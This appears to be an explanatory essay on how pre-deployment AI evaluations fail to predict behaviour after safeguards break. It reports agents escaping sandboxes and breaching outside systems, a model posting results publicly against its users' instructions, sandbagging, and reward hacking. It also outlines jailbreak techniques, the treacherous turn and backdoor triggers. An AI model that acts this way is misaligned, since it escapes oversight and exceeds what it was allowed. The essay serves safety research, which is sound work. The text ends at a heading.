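# How well pre-deployment evaluations predict AI behaviour after safeguards fail

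## What the tests measure and what a safeguard failure changes

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system before its release to learn what it can do or tends to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do much of this testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Governments do less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Whether a model is released depends partly on the results.

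Most testing takes place while the system's safeguards work. A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harm by an AI system, such as safety training, a filter on its answers, a monitor, or isolation from the internet. The test results may not hold once the safeguards have failed. This concern became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps) broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that halting those agents gives no assurance of control over more capable ones.

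### Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers push it to its limit, with tools, extra software and repeated attempts. Capture-the-flag exercises, borrowed from the training of human security staff, are a typical case. The tester hides a piece of text inside a computer system, and the model has to get past the defences to retrieve it. Such a test can confirm that a capability exists but cannot prove that it is missing, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls this an asymmetry.

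Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. In an example like one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a tester asks a chatbot for its opinion of a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of five, and the chatbot only praises it. A model that counts syllables well may still answer this way, so a capability score would not have revealed the flattery. Researchers test for more serious tendencies, such as deception and power-seeking, in the same way.

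Tests of safeguard strength measure how hard it is to get past a model's protections. In a prompt injection test, the attacker feeds the model text designed to circumvent its safeguards, and the tester records whether any attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a success rate of about 50% within ten tries, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, though the rate had been falling. Grey and Segerie use "control" only for a harder test, in which the model itself is the attacker and the tester checks whether the safety measures withstand its attempts to get round them.

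### How safeguards fail

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers stack them, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. They may filter dangerous material out of the training data, and they train the model to give answers that human raters approve of. They add classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its written reasoning. Agents may also run inside a sandbox, an environment that limits their access to the internet and other computers. After release, developers watch usage for signs of abuse. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues drew these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover.

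Layering safeguards helps only if the layers don't all miss the same attacks. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three. It is hard to be sure that layers will fail independently. The UN panel's brief on the July breach, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response as layers that failed at once.

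Users bypass safeguards by finding inputs that the safety training did not cover. Researchers have done this by putting harmful requests in the past tense, writing them in Swahili, and splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. In all these cases the system does what a person asked, and the harm depends on that person's aims and the system's capability.

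Sometimes a model has no safeguards to bypass. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published, can run it without the developer's filters and monitors and can train away its refusals, and so can anyone who steals the parameters of an unpublished model. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that fewer than 100 training examples can be enough to reverse techniques that make a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge. Companies also use models internally before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the non-profit evaluator METR, points out that pre-deployment testing does not catch a system misbehaving during training or internal use. Testers may also leave safeguards off on purpose. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the missing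 guardrails in the July evaluation were a design choice.

The system can also overcome a safeguard itself, for example by finding an unguarded route out of its sandbox or by using credentials it was not meant to have. By November 2026, a UK House of Commons committee had described agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). An escape of this kind reveals some of the system's tendencies, while the theft of a model reveals nothing new about them. Escaped systems are therefore a biased sample of tested systems, and average behaviour in the tests may be a poor guide to what they do next.

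### What is different afterwards

The most obvious change when a safeguard fails is that the agent can take more actions. An agent without internet access cannot write to a stranger, rent a server or copy files to one. A test under those limits cannot measure how often the agent would do such things if it could, and a count of zero reflects the sandbox's restrictions at least as much as the agent's tendencies. Testers can simulate servers and strangers, but they have to think of them beforehand.

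The inputs also change. Someone attacking a model picks unusual inputs because the usual ones do not work. An agent on the open internet encounters error messages, half-finished websites and software, none of which testers wrote.

Supervision may be absent or come too late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats monitoring mainly as a means of detection and escalation, which lowers risk only if somebody intervenes promptly, for example by restricting access or rolling the system back. If a model has been stolen or downloaded, the developer has no monitoring on that copy.

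Mistakes are easier to undo in a test than in deployment. When an agent runs a destructive command in a test, it loses points and the tester resets the machine. A database deleted in deployment stays deleted, and the agent continues from the damaged state. Some safeguard failures are also permanent. A developer can take a model off a public service, but nobody can recall parameters that strangers have downloaded. METR similarly distinguishes between using a model and possessing one. Stopping use removes the risks of use, but a trained model could still be stolen even if it is never trained further.

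### Two terms of risk

Elementary probability gives a compact way to put all this. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards fail over some period, and let *H* stand for the expected harm in each case. The overall risk is then

$$R = (1-p)\,H_{\text{hold}} + p\,H_{\text{fail}}.$$

Ordinary tests mostly estimate $H_{\text{hold}}$. Testers send the finished product, with its refusals and filters in place, requests like those its users might send, and count the bad answers. Tests of safeguard strength give some information about *p*, but only for the attacks the testers tried. Information about $H_{\text{fail}}$ comes mainly from capability testing, especially on what METR calls a "helpful-only" model, one trained to carry out requests without any mitigations. Such a test shows what a malicious user could extract once the refusals are gone, but not what the system would do on its own initiative.

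An invented example shows why the neglected term, harm after safeguards fail, deserves attention. Suppose safeguards fail in one period out of a thousand, and the expected harm per period is 1 unit when they hold ($H_{\text{hold}}$) and 10,000 units when they fail. The total expected harm is then about 11 units per period, of which 10 come from failure. A developer who halves the harm in ordinary use lowers the total by less than 5 per cent, however well tests document the improvement. If the harm from failure is actually 1,000 units, the total is about 2, and if it is 100,000, the total is about 101. With other numbers, harm in ordinary use would dominate, so the example doesn't show that failures are the larger danger. It does show that measuring $H_{\text{hold}}$ precisely isn't enough to determine which is larger.

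*p* also combines bypass, absence and escape, which differ in probability and consequence. For a downloaded model stripped of its protections, *p* is 1, so the first term is zero, and tests of the protected product measure a different system from the one in use.

### Predictive validity and distribution shift

Predictive validity is how closely test results match later behaviour in the conditions the test is meant to cover. Suppose an agent altered the grading script 20 times in 1,000 sandboxed programming tasks to get a better score. One might predict that the agent will also cheat on gradable tasks after a safeguard failure, which is a forecast of the kind of behaviour. A bolder forecast would include the direction of change, such as more frequent cheating once no monitor is running. The boldest would give a rate, such as 2 per cent or 10 per cent of tasks. A forecast that is right about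 the kind of behaviour but badly wrong about the rate is still useful because it helps defenders know where to look, but calculating the risk requires an accurate rate.

Current tests are weakest at estimating how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Carroll (2026) judged that most evaluations give limited evidence about this because they cover too few situations, represent real use badly and are generally recognisable as tests. Kaur (2026) raises a more fundamental problem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A harm rate depends on the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way of sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

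Kaur asks three things of a test before anyone extends its result to untested conditions. It needs enough trials, its inputs must represent those of deployment, and a pass must reflect something more general than having learned to pass. A safeguard failure strikes at the demand for representative inputs. The general name for the trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later meets. If *w(x)* is the share of situations of type *x*, and *b(x)* is the rate of misbehaviour in them, the overall rate is

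$$r = \sum_x w(x)\,b(x).$$

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of routine tasks and in 5 per cent of tasks where something blocks its way. If one task in twenty is blocked, the overall rate is about 0.35 per cent. If three in ten are blocked, it is about 1.6 per cent, more than four times as high, although the agent has not changed. Anyone who knows the new mix of tasks can correct for this milder kind of shift by recalculating the overall rate from the old test results. That correction is impossible for a situation that was absent from the tests, because its *b(x)* is unknown, and containment failures tend to produce such situations.

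Changes much smaller than a safeguard failure can shift a model's measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the questions, and the choice of format could reverse the ranking of models. For agents, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) requires that the results of any broad propensity test carry over to other situations and other scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools).

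### The evaluation gap

Performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a general problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap" in their 2026 edition. Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, which inflates their scores, and testers cannot test some dangerous capabilities without asking the model to do something dangerous. In experiments, models have also performed worse on evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging.

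A sound test can still fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Across more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models also have too many possible uses for test designers to foresee every way they could fail. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

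These two studies use evidence from before December 2025 and concern people asking for information and advice, with no escaped agent or stolen model. They therefore document a gap in the part of the risk that tests estimate best. After a safeguard failure, the gap in propensity is probably wider because the situation is unfamiliar. The gap in capability could be narrower, since a system with more tools and fewer restrictions is closer to the conditions that capability testers try to create.

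## What a clean test result proves about untested conditions

A clean result, in which the model does nothing harmful, limits how often the model can plausibly misbehave in conditions like those of the test. Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in a series of operations. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate much above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.5 per cent.

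The derivation is short. A system that fails at a true rate *q* passes all *n* trials with probability $(1-q)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which such a lucky run has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful answers to any of them could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

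A low failure rate can still cause a lot of harm. Ten thousand trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, which would mean 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day.

The true rate may also be far below the limit. Drug companies apply the rule of three to side effects that were absent from their trials and came to light only after the drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can overstate how often a side effect occurs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a related Bayesian objection that a cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a further calculation. The paper recommends starting from a probability distribution based on everything already known, because supposedly neutral starting points give different results. After 520 clean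 prompts, for instance, one common neutral choice gives an average harm rate of 0.19 per cent and another gives 0.10 per cent.

A thousand clean runs in a sandbox put an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate in that sandbox only, because the formula for the bound includes the number of trials but not their conditions.

### How far a clean result can move belief

Even within the tested conditions, a clean result may be weak evidence. Kaur's July 2026 preprint offers a way to measure how strong that evidence is. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor, but the central argument is elementary algebra that anyone can check.

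Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that its harm rate is some elevated value *q*, or that it is half of that. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between them on a fixed testing budget. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-nq/2}.$$

Suppose *q* is 0.1 per cent and the test has 520 prompts. A model with the elevated rate passes cleanly 59 per cent of the time, and a model with half that rate passes 77 per cent of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by only 0.77, which lowers an initial probability of 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

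The table converts Kaur's figures into beliefs. Each row starts from a 50 per cent belief that the model has the elevated rate, and the last column gives the number of clean prompts that would reduce the odds of this tenfold.

| Elevated harm rate | Belief after 520 clean prompts | Belief after one harm in 520 | Clean prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
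| 0.01% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 67% | 460,514 |

If the elevated harm rate is 1 per cent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm on Kaur's logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with the elevated rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts and a model with half that rate between two and three, so even one harm is fewer than either rate predicts. If the elevated rate is 0.1 per cent, one harm favours the elevated rate and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. The two results carry equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13 per cent.

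As harm gets rarer, a clean result approaches worthlessness, because both hypotheses predict it almost every time. Reducing the odds by a factor *k* takes about $2\ln k/q$ clean prompts. If a developer can afford at most *N* prompts, the lowest elevated rate for which that is possible is therefore

$$q_{\min} \approx \frac{2\ln k}{N}.$$

A clean result on 100,000 prompts can meet the modest requirement of halving the odds that a model is unsafe only if the harm being tested for would occur at a rate of at least 0.0014 per cent, or about one in 72,000. If the harm is rarer than that, a clean result on a benchmark of feasible size cannot certify safety. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well.

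The required factor depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

A clean result would be only slightly stronger evidence if the elevated rate were compared with a perfectly safe alternative instead of with half that rate. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1 per cent, belief in the elevated rate would fall from 50 to 37 per cent instead of to 44. Better scoring helps more. If testers also count borderline answers, the event becomes more common, and a category of harm may move above the boundary. The evidence would then be about borderline answers, and testers would still need to show how these relate to catastrophic ones.

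Kaur's calculations also require independent prompts, but test designers often write many variants of a few templates. If each template has 25 variants and the answers to those variants have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, that would raise the upper limit from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent. Published results rarely include enough detail for this correction. Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328 in its 2023 model card for Claude 2, but testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers therefore cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

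### A condition the tests almost never meet

Adding test prompts cannot make up for using the wrong kind. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, because Kaur had no large collection of real attacks. In general, though, a model could behave well on every input the tests are likely to include and badly on nearly every input it receives later. Unless something links the two sets of inputs, a clean result puts no upper limit on later harm.

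*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026), also a preprint, calculates how large the resulting error can be. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test drives included little snow and whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a random test meets some condition, such as snow, and $\delta$ the probability of meeting it in deployment. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between situations with and without the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one model is always safe, and another behaves identically except when the condition holds, when it does *L* more harm on average. In deployment, the two models' average harm differs by at least $\delta L$.

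A series of *m* random tests misses the condition entirely with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. When that happens, the two models leave identical records, and an evaluator who sees only the records has to give both the same estimate. That estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava turns this reasoning into a lower bound. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for the worse-estimated model is at least

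$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a condition occurs in one test in 10,000 but always in deployment, and determines whether harm is zero or the maximum. Then $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $\delta = 1$ and $L = 1$. After 1,000 tests the bound is $0.25 \times 0.905$, or about 0.23, barely below the 0.25 it would be with no tests. An evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, and that many tests lower the bound to about 0.012. The true error is larger than these figures suggest. With no tests, the best guess between a harm of 0 and a harm of 1 is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way, twice the bound.

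Safeguard failure can be treated as the rare condition. If the question is how a model behaves once its safeguards have failed, then $\delta$ is 1 by definition. The worked example would then describe a test programme in which safeguards happen to fail in one run out of 10,000. If they hold in every run, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ equals 1 and the bound stays at 0.25 no matter how many tests the developer runs.

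This is a worst-case result. Srivastava constructs a model that shows no sign of its harmful behaviour until the condition holds, and acknowledges that typical trained models may differ. A real model that would cause harm after a safeguard failure might already behave oddly in milder situations, such as when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. Ordinary tests could then detect signs of the problem. The theorem does not settle whether real models show such signs, which is an empirical question.

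### What a link between the two conditions would require

Ordinary test results can support a forecast only if something connects the tested conditions to the later ones. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) worked out what that connection has to include for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two groups. A typical example is a spam filter trained on one group of people's email and then used on someone else's. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts these results among the foundational ones in its field.

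Call the original setting the source, *S*, and the new one the target, *T*. For a classifier *h*, leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

$$\text{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(S,T) + \lambda.$$

A classifier's error rate in the new setting is at most its error rate in the old one, plus half of a measure of how different the settings are, plus the combined error of the single classifier that does best across both. Applying this to an agent takes some simplification, such as treating each decision as a choice between going ahead and holding back. The tests are then the old setting, and the situations after a safeguard failure are the new one.

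Testers can measure $\text{err}_S(h)$, the agent's rate of wrong decisions in tests. They cannot measure the other two terms before a failure:

- **The divergence, *D(S,T)*.** This is large if two classifiers of the same family can agree in one setting and disagree in the other. To estimate it, researchers collect samples from both settings and train a program to tell them apart. Nobody has to label the right decision for each sample, but somebody does need samples from after the failure.
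- **The joint error, λ.** This includes errors made in the target setting, so measuring it requires both samples from after the failure and a judgement of the right decision in each. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if λ is large, no classifier does well in both settings, and learning from the source alone is hopeless.

Suppose an agent decides wrongly in 0.1 per cent of tests, half the divergence is 0.1, and λ is 0.02. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 12.1 per cent after the failure, nearly all of it from the terms that testers could not measure. In the extreme case, two classifiers agree on every test and disagree on every situation after the failure, much as Srivastava's two models do. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate. The actual error may be much lower than the bound, so a large bound does not show that the agent will behave badly.

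Formal safety certificates also cover only the conditions they were defined for. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying, before deployment, that a system's probability of failure stays below a chosen limit within a defined range of inputs. The proposal relies on a detector to flag inputs outside that range while the system runs, but a safeguard failure may disable that detector too.

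### Creating the rare condition on purpose

Because testers know what safeguard failure consists of, they can simulate it instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. Some developers and institutes have done this by switching off a filter or building a simulated internet outside the sandbox. Simulating the failure raises $\varepsilon$ from near zero to 1. The rule of three then applies to the simulated condition, and 3,000 independent clean runs would put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the model's failure rate in that simulation.

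The remaining source of error is the difference between the simulated failure and a real one. In Srivastava's formulation, if the probability of any set of situations differs by at most $\tau$ between the two, using the simulation adds an error of at most $\tau L$. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, a simulation showing no harm would be compatible with an average harm of up to 0.2 in a real failure. But $\tau$ is no easier to measure before the failure than Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. A model that can distinguish a simulation from a real failure could also behave differently in each.

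Srivastava proves a separate theorem about adaptive testers, who choose each test in the light of earlier answers. The bound on their error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the worked example, this bound is about 0.00002, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the bound for random testing. The proof places the harmful condition at random among all possible inputs, so no strategy for choosing tests can find it faster than chance. But random placement also makes the condition, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that skilled testers must miss a condition that is rare in tests and common in deployment.

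Srivastava uses cryptography to reach that stronger conclusion. In this construction, the harmful behaviour has a trigger that works like a password. Whoever controls the deployment can produce the password at will, but a tester without the secret key cannot find it in any feasible time, given standard but unproven assumptions. The result is more relevant to backdoors planted in a model than to ordinary safeguard failure, because developers need no secret key to turn off their own filters.

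Kaur is more optimistic about skilled testing. An expert might run a campaign that adapts each attack to the model's last answer and draws out harm with probability 0.9 from an unsafe model and 0.1 from an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated harm rate of 0.1 per cent. A campaign that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. These numbers are illustrative, and no published attack method has been shown to have them.

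To use this argument, testers would have to measure how often their campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, a rate developers almost never report. They would also have to count a campaign of a hundred linked attacks as one trial. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and the comparison model does not, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

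### Inspecting the model's internals

All of these bounds concern evaluators who see only a model's outputs. Srivastava's last theorem concerns "white-box" evaluators, who can also use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the dangerous condition is active. If the probe's accuracy is known, the number of samples that suffices to estimate deployment harm is

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 a^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

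Here *a* is the acceptable error, $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and $\gamma$ is the quality of the probe, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). With a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both directions, an acceptable error of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 62,000 samples. The evaluator needs that many from the tests and the same number from deployment, but the deployment samples do not exist for a safeguard failure that has not yet happened.

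The proof also has problems. Partway through, Srivastava tries a smaller constant, finds that it does not work and replaces it. A correction for the probe's mistakes also fails when the condition is rare. Suppose the condition occurs in one sample in 10,000 and always causes the maximum harm of 1. With the same 90 per cent probe, the correction gives an estimated harm of only about 0.001 under that condition, because nearly all of the probe's alarms are false and the formula does not allow for this. The theorem is best read as a sketch of how internal evidence might help, and it does not establish that a probe could replace experience of the failure.

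Other researchers use a model's internals to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in random samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often small models choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as their next output. One approach searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Another fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives possible tokens and extrapolates from it. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search-based approach did best.

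In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models with one, two or four layers. Their method reaches a rare event in stages, each time keeping the internal states that come closest to producing the target token. Eight stages that each keep one state in ten would correspond to a probability of one in 100 million, though no single stage involves a rare event. Searching for inputs that produce the target token often found none for the rarest tokens, and so gave an estimate of zero.

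The staged method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it, so a developer worried about catastrophic harm might reasonably prefer the older method.

These techniques could eventually estimate harm rates far below Kaur's boundary for benchmarks. But they estimate the probability of a single token, while an escaped agent does harm over many steps. They also require the researcher to specify the distribution of inputs in advance. A developer can approximate that distribution for ordinary use by sampling real conversations, but has no comparable source for the situations an agent will face after its safeguards fail.

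## The argument that behaviour after loss of control cannot be tested in advance

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, think that better tests will never fill this gap. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once people lose control of a system, it has options that it never had in tests.
2. Many different goals and dispositions would produce the same behaviour in tests.
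3. Nothing in the test results picks out the safe ones.
4. The first real trial may be irreversible.

If all four premises are true, developers can find out how a system behaves after a loss of control only by losing control of it, and by then they may be unable to use what they learn. The premises come mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit. These writers mostly had in mind systems far more capable than people, so applying their reasoning to the agents of 2026 requires further argument.

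The premise about new options is nearly true by definition, since containing a system means withholding options from it. Two different dispositions can also, as a matter of logic, agree on every test in a finite set. The rest of the argument is empirical, and researchers would have to find out whether training produces dispositions that look alike in tests but diverge after control is lost, whether any evidence can tell them apart, and how severe a loss of control must be to be irreversible.

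### Options that a contained system does not have

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a powerful AI's good behaviour in a sandbox does not show that it is safe to release. A system with harmful goals would also cooperate, he reasoned, if it was intelligent enough to see that good behaviour would get it released. In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the system would behave well while it was weak and turn on its operators once it was strong enough to succeed.

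A hypothetical example shows why more testing would not help. Suppose that, measured by its own goals, a system gains 1 unit from cooperating, 10 units from a successful escape and nothing from a failed one. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. In a sandbox where the chance is 1 per cent, the system cooperates in every test, however many the testers run. If somebody later leaves open a route with a 50 per cent chance of success, the system tries to escape at the first opportunity, even though its goals have not changed.

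The turn does not require deceit. Bostrom also imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it behaves as the sponsor hoped. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Even if the AI had answered every question in the earlier tests honestly, its answers might not have warned anyone, because it had not yet thought of the electrodes.

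The numerical example assumes a system that calculates perfectly, but real systems make mistakes. If the system overestimated its chances of escape in one test out of 500, it would make about six escape attempts in 3,000 tests. Nearly all of them would fail, and the testers could study them. Failures also vary in severity, and developers can learn from small ones before they face a large one.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out this gradual view. The company does not expect to foresee every problem "solely from theoretical principles", and wants to learn by deploying systems step by step and testing them in the real world. The company describes one such case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.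 For example, it bypassed its sandbox's restrictions and posted results on a public website, although its users had told it to post them only on the company's Slack.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can halt a session. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

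OpenAI accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and argues that developers should therefore combine tests with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI thus concedes much of the argument against testing, but its approach makes advance prediction less important as long as early failures are small.

The episode supports the gradual view, though OpenAI is reporting on its own product and the replay covered only situations where OpenAI already knew of a problem. It also shows that the approach can lag behind new models. Earlier models usually gave up at the limits of the sandbox, so tests on them revealed little about how persistent their successor would be. OpenAI published its account in July 2026, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face.

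The gradual view depends on small failures arriving early enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, examine the same assumption about capabilities. AI companies hope to see "precursor" abilities, milder versions of a dangerous skill, in time to prepare for the dangerous one. But the dangerous ability could follow before the next scheduled test, or one underlying improvement could produce both at once, without warning. Barnett and Thiergart work at MIRI, so their paper develops the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares and is not an independent check on it.

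Bostrom replied to the gradual view that engineers could draw the wrong lesson from a run of small failures. He imagined years of accidents with driverless vehicles and military drones, most of them caused by poor judgement. In his scenario, smarter systems have fewer accidents, so engineers conclude that greater intelligence makes systems safer. The trend reverses when a system becomes intelligent enough to see the advantage of waiting before it misbehaves. Whether real systems would pass through a clumsy stage, in which they try to misbehave and get caught, is an empirical question. If they do, developers need to record the failed attempts. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi proposes that companies treat an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it.

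### Different goals behind the same behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how the same good behaviour can be consistent with two different goals. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through an obstacle course. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, clearing the obstacles as skilfully as before.

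The researchers wanted the agent to go for the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same score on the training levels. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In another of the paper's games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. On levels with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

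Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that when an outside process selects a system for its results, one should expect the system's aims to differ from those results. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet few people have that as their explicit aim. In the environment where our ancestors evolved, wanting sex and caring for children were close enough to wanting descendants, but contraception later allowed people to have sex without having children. Evolution is a loose analogy for training a neural network, though, since developers choose the training data, inspect the results and can start again.

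In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that very little follows from the fact that many goals fit the same tests. The vast majority of functions that fit a network's training data would give nonsense on new data. Counting functions would therefore lead us to predict that neural networks never work outside their training set, but they regularly do. Training favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and many researchers think that it favours simple, general ones. A disposition such as "do what the user asked, within the limits the user set" might then carry over to new situations better than a complicated one with an exception for when monitoring fails.

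Belrose and Pope's objection defeats an argument based only on counting, but it does not show that training favours safe solutions, because a simple disposition can also be the wrong one. "Run to the right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin", since the agent can follow it without recognising coins. Likewise, "get the highest score by whatever means work" is a short rule that would explain both good behaviour in a well-guarded test and reward hacking in a badly guarded one.

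The researchers largely fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour by moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels. They could do this because they knew that training had failed to separate the coin from the end of the level. For loss of control, training would have to separate behaving well from behaving well only while people are in charge. Developers would therefore have to put the system in situations where people do not seem to be in charge, and the result would depend on how good the simulation was. The CoinRun agent was also small and learned one game from scratch. The experiment shows that goal misgeneralisation occurs, but it does not estimate how often it occurs in large models trained on human writing.

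### Whether the results can pick out the safe system

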